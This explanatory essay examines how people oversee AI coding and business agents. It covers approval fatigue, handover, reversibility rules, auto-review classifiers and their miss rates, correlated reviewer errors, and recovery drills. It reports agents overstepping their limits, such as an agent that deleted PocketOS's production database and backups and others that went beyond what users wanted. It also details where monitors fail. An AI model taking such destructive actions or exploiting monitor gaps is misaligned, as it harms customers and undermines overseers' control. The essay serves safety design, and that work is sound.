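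Stopping an agent can limit damage that accumulates over several actions, but it comes too late once the agent has sent a single destructive call. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds but needed only one request, so stopping the agent after it sent that request would not have prevented the deletion.

### Approving without reading

Approval can prevent a single destructive call if the person reads and understands the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They coded in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

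Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. But that lack of risk wouldn't explain why the testers caught fewer commands as sessions went on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

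In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure doesn't show how many people approve prompts without reading them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues examined.

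In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes less often approved without close review four types of action, including destructive commands.

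Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, though, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

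### Interrupting and noticing

Experienced users rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupted about 5% of its work steps. Experienced users gave full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions and interrupted about 9% of steps.

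The person took over in only a minority of these interruptions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 7% of cases the person had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the person wanted to do the next step, such as testing or deployment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

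A person has to notice an agent's error before they can stop or correct it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

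Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is right, and the time they spent reviewing it is somewhat better evidence.

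Programmers who were better at Python fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so supervising agents may not teach people what they need to know to catch an agent's mistakes.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

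The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a process plant, the remaining tasks include handling abnormal situations. Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the routine work that kept them in practice.

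An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots and may set the process oscillating. They can't easily tell whether a reading reflects a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment. The process has probably already gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so watching a screen doesn't preserve the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

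The loss of skill can take years to appear. Bainbridge noted concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company that recently handed refund processing to an agent may be in the same position, because its clerks still know the procedure but their successors will never have used it.

In their 2025 guidance for plants, CISA and its partner agencies repeated the warning that manual skills can fade. They added that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them when AI directly influences control. The guidance doesn't measure how quickly skills fade.

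The evidence on software developers consists mostly of reported worries. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 named gradually losing their own understanding of the code as a leading concern. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described their coding skills as "getting rusty".

### What a handover must contain

Someone who takes over a half-finished task needs more than the ability to do it from the beginning. In the migration example, the person would need:

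| Requirement | In the migration | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of finished, pending and uncertain steps | Which batches the agent has copied and which programs it has redirected | The person repeats some records and skips others |
| A list of effects that have left the system | Invoices that the billing program sent from the new database | Customers receive duplicate invoices, or nobody corrects the wrong ones |
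| Working credentials | Permission to change both databases and redirect the programs | The person can see the fault but can't repair it |
| Skill at the task | Knowledge of both layouts and of the conversion | The repair adds new errors |

The record of the agent's actions should come from ordinary logging software, not from the agent's own account. It should include any programs the agent has started, because they may keep running after the agent stops. Even a complete log takes time to understand. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than a list of readings.

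A person taking over from a failed agent may have less than half an hour, and the agent may have worked alone for longer than that. According to The Decoder, the median work step in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The person who takes over from an agent also needs credentials set up in advance, as PocketOS's founder found when only Railway could restore the database. If the person and the agent share an account, revoking the agent's access also locks the person out. A separate account avoids this, provided somebody has checked that it works.

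### Work too fast for any team

At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, a pace a person can sustain. Agents may work faster than any available team can. Suppose a company's agents issue 2,000 refunds an hour and a clerk can issue 10. If the agents stop, a team of 30 clerks can handle 300 an hour, so the queue grows by 1,700 an hour and reaches 13,600 after eight hours. To keep up, the company would need 200 trained clerks at short notice.

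Approval runs into the same limit. If 40 agents each take six important actions a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, checking them all takes 120 people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Bainbridge argued more generally that when a computer decides faster than people and weighs more factors, a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

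Adding agents also makes faults harder to contain. If all 40 run on the same model, they can all misread a new rule at once, leaving the 30 clerks to take over everything at the same time. A realistic plan would have the clerks take over only part of the work. They could pay the most urgent refunds and tell the other customers to expect a delay. The company has to choose those priorities beforehand, because the queue grows while people discuss them.

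### Alarms, summaries, drills and slower execution

Alarms help people notice problems sooner. Bainbridge considered them essential where a person must quickly spot a rare event, but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

The 48,000-file deletion shows how hard it can be to set an alarm. The clean-up was supposed to delete about 7,300 files, so an alarm set below that number would have sounded even on a correct run. An alarm set at 8,000 deletions would have sounded after about 15 seconds at the average speed, when about 6,900 live files were already gone. An alarm for any deletion outside the folder of copies would have sounded at the first live file, provided the monitoring software checked where the links led.

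If the alarm only alerts a person, and that person takes 10 seconds to respond, another 4,700 files are deleted. Software that pauses the deletion when the alarm sounds would save most of them. Bainbridge similarly argued that plant failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

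In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, which supports using alarms that identify a particular fault. A visible failure did less to keep them alert afterwards. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

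The evidence for handover summaries is less direct. Wu and colleagues found that 58% of developers consider it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. One asked for agents to explain clearly what they had changed before requesting approval. These answers show a need for such summaries, but the survey didn't test whether a summary helps anyone take over. In the TaskVM study, participants who had a list of changes still often misunderstood what the agent had done, which suggests that a list is not enough.

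Drills address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A company could stop an agent partway through a task in a copy of the system and time how long a person takes to finish it. Clerks could also process a share of real refunds themselves each week.

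In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone may explain the gain. Planting faults in live work to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators who see artificial failures will stop trusting the system.

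Slower execution reduces the rate in the time-budget formula. If the clean-up had been limited to 10 deletions a second, at most 200 files would have been lost during a 20-second response. Its 7,300 legitimate deletions would have taken about 12 minutes instead of about 14 seconds, a minor delay for a job that ran once. Bainbridge similarly proposed that any computer whose decisions a person must monitor in detail should make them at a rate the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

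The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence from users is about their preferences rather than how much harm they prevent. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 people preferred to check in with the agent at key milestones. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. A slower pace helps only if someone is watching or an alarm alerts them. At 10 deletions a second, an unwatched agent would still have deleted all 48,218 files in under an hour and a half.

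## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

No single substitute covers everything an agent does, so a company has to choose among them for each kind of action. A workable rule is to go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

| Question | If the answer is yes | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Would a tested restore bring back everything the action changes? | The agent acts alone | Copying a batch of records into the new database |
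| Can the action wait? | Software holds it until it passes a check | Emailing customers about the move |
| Does a working compensating action exist, at an acceptable loss? | The agent acts, up to a spending limit | Renting an extra server that the company can cancel for a fee |
| Does the task still need the action? | A person decides each time | Sending bank details to the payment company, whose reply the agent needs |

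If all four answers are no, the agent doesn't get the permission.

When an action has several effects, the strictest answer for any of them applies to the whole action. For example, if changing an address also triggers an email, the change has to wait for a check. Delaying an irreversible action doesn't make it reversible. The company could wait a month before deleting the old database to give people time to notice the missing country codes, but a person should still approve the deletion before it happens.

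Most designs let agents read freely. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that also lets agents edit the user's project folders without asking. The platform always requires approval for changes elsewhere in the user's files, because an agent could otherwise rewrite the settings that limit its own permissions.

Reading can still lead to harm if the agent later sends out what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs to find where different policies would have stopped to ask. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have stopped all 29, while a simpler policy that only separates reading from writing would have stopped 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard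 asked about as often as the simpler policy (1,904 times versus 1,895). The replay can't show how people would have answered these requests.

### Running a command before approving it

The rule depends on knowing what an action will do, which may not be clear from the text of a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another, the project's own definition of "clean" also deletes the source code and its history.

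The Caper system takes a snapshot and runs an agent's command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives a separate language model a short report of the changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Of 102 tasks where a tool concealed something harmful, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of these harmless versions, while the same model without the report blocked 61.8%. An approval typically took about three seconds.

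One of the six systems was YoloFS, the file system described earlier, which leaves the agent to undo its own bad changes. On a second benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network, so it can't test an action that needs a real reply from outside. It also checks only typed commands, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried to evade it.

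### Measured shares of irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. The company sampled 998,481 calls from its public API and used Claude to classify each one from its context. Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% as having a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

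The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, so the share could be much higher in other kinds of work. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21% of their 536 tools irreversible. The two studies use different definitions and cover different tools, but the gap suggests that irreversible tools make up a smaller share of agents' calls than of the tools available to them.

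*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 needed permission to leave the agent's sandbox. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

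The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures measure how often the reviewers intervene, not how many of the actions were irreversible.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, of which 10 are irreversible and should go to a person. A classifier sorts the changes and misses 5% of the irreversible ones, so on average 0.5 a day go ahead unreviewed. If one irreversible action in 500 is a mistake, the expected number of unreviewed irreversible mistakes is:

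10 × 0.05 × 1/500 = 0.001 a day, or one in about 1,000 days

All these numbers are invented, and the result is optimistic. The 5% is the classifier's miss rate across all irreversible actions, most of which are correct. The calculation should use the miss rate among mistaken irreversible actions, which may be far higher, because the misunderstanding that leads to a bad action can also lead to a wrong label. The agent in the PocketOS case believed that the volume it deleted belonged only to the test system. If it had labelled its own action, it would probably have called the deletion harmless.

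Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to separate the two judgments. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action. It doesn't see the results of earlier calls either. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's name from a lookup or made it up.

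In Anthropic's tests, this classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

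*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same system on requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. The system missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of those actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Because the test used deliberately ambiguous requests, the 81% is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use.

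With 10 irreversible actions a day and one mistake in 500, the agent makes an irreversible mistake every 50 days on average. The miss rate among those mistakes determines how many go unreviewed:

| Miss rate among mistaken actions | Average time between unreviewed mistakes |
|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | 1,000 days |
| 17% (Anthropic's 52 actions) | 294 days |
| 81% (deliberately ambiguous requests) | 62 days |
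| 100% | 50 days |

The calculation also leaves out mistakes that reviewers approve. The 1,053 paid testers in the study described earlier approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better here, the agent would cause an irreversible mistake about every 57 days, even with a classifier that missed only 5%. Someone who reviews ten requests a day should do better than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts, but may still miss some mistakes.

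People may also miss the cases that the classifier misses. Anthropic reports that a later version of its classifier let through 116 of the testers' dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of these (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each miss a share p of bad actions and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that both miss is:

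p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 5% and their errors are independent, together they would miss 0.25%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies. At that correlation, the two reviewers together would miss 2.9%, so the second would catch less than half of what the first missed. The models were choosing the better of two answers, not reviewing tool calls, so the correlation for tool calls may differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

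A single misunderstanding can also cause many mistakes in a row, which an average error rate doesn't show. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), written about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and once the total reaches a limit, the agent must stop until a person renews its authority. With a limit of 3, an agent that misread a refund policy could make three irreversible payments before it had to stop. Someone other than the agent would still have to assign the scores.

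### The agencies' guidance of May 2026

In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to expand the agents' access and independence in stages, and to reduce an agent's independence if it fails.

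The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

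Some of this advice needs more detail before a company can apply it. For example, stopping is a poor default halfway through the migration. The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If those agents share blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to "known-good agent behaviours". This may prevent another mistake, but it doesn't repair damage already done. Going back to last month's version of the migration agent, for instance, would not restore the country codes. The company has to restore the agent and the data separately, and it needs someone who can do the work if the earlier version fails too.

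### The cost of safeguards and who pays it

Companies that sell agents argue that frequent approvals remove much of an agent's value. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page. They add that approval prompts can make users less safe, because frustrated users turn the sandbox off or write rules that allow every command beginning with "python". With automatic review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often.

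Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Users at business customers that adopted automatic review also submit about 25% more code changes. These customers may have differed from the rest before adopting it, and the number of changes is a weak measure of their value. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

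The opposing argument is that when an agent has wide authority and no tested recovery, other people bear the harm. PocketOS chose its agent and Railway decided how its delete command worked, but the rental firms and their customers had their Saturday disrupted. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists harm to both the company and those customers.

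A company that counts only its own losses may rationally skip a safeguard that is worth having. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding an action for review costs the company $200 in delay, while skipping the review carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, $45,000 of which would fall on customers. The expected loss is $500, so the review is worth its cost. But the company's share of that expected loss is only $50, so it saves money by skipping the review unless a contract or a court makes it pay for the rest.

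The two sides are partly arguing about different actions. The evidence of lost productivity comes mostly from approval prompts for routine commands, while the worst harm comes from a few actions that affect outsiders. In the earlier calculation, approving all 1,000 changes at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours a day, while reviewing only the ten irreversible ones for five minutes each would take 50 minutes. The two sides do disagree about actions that are both irreversible and urgent, because any review may take longer than the task allows.

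### Whether an undo button encourages risk

People may take more risks if they believe they can undo the result. Undo buttons exist partly to allow this, and it does no harm as long as the undo works. It becomes dangerous when people are also confident about effects the undo can't reverse. People in the TaskVM study put more trust in the interface with a rollback button, but they supervised recorded runs, so the study couldn't show whether they would have given the agent riskier work.

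There is better evidence that designers relax checks on actions they expect to be able to undo. Claude Code's automatic review lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a check, because people can review the edits through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes much of the system's high miss rate to these unchecked edits. An edit to a settings file is easy to reverse until another program reads the file and acts on it.

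### Drills before wider authority

An agent's backups and human stand-ins may go unused for months, unlike a plant's basic control loops, which run every day. A company should therefore count backups and stand-ins as recovery paths only after testing them. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

A useful restore drill would have four steps:

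1. Carry out the agent's action in a realistic copy of the system.
2. Have somebody make a legitimate change afterwards.
3. Restore the earlier state, using only the accounts and instructions that staff would have in a real incident.
4. Check that the agent's change has gone and the later one has survived, and record how long the restore took.

PocketOS would have failed at the third step, because the deletion also removed the backups its staff could reach. A shop that loses the afternoon's orders by restoring its whole database would fail at the fourth step.

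A company can test its fallback with a handover drill, in which a person finishes a task that the agent left incomplete. That person should have only the agent's log and their own user account. The company can then compare how long they take with how long its customers could wait.

A few successful drills are limited evidence. If n independent drills all succeed, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

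1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 successful drills the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, and after 60 it could be almost 5%. Real incidents may also be harder than the drills. A company can automate restore drills and run them every night, but handover drills take up people's time, so the company will usually have weaker evidence about whether people can take over.

Drill results can determine how much authority the agent gets. *PegasusAI Studio* describes three levels. At the lowest, the agent only proposes changes. At the middle level, it makes changes but asks before making any outside the user's project folders, and at the highest it acts without confirmation. A company could require successful restore drills before granting the middle level, and successful handover drills as well before granting the highest. Operators at Yokkaichi similarly spent six months entering the AI's recommendations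 by hand before letting it control the valves.

A passed drill also goes out of date. The company may shorten how long it keeps backups, a supplier may change what a command does, or the only clerk who knew the old procedure may leave. The company should repeat the drill after any such change. If the drill fails, the company should withdraw the permission that relied on it until a later drill succeeds.
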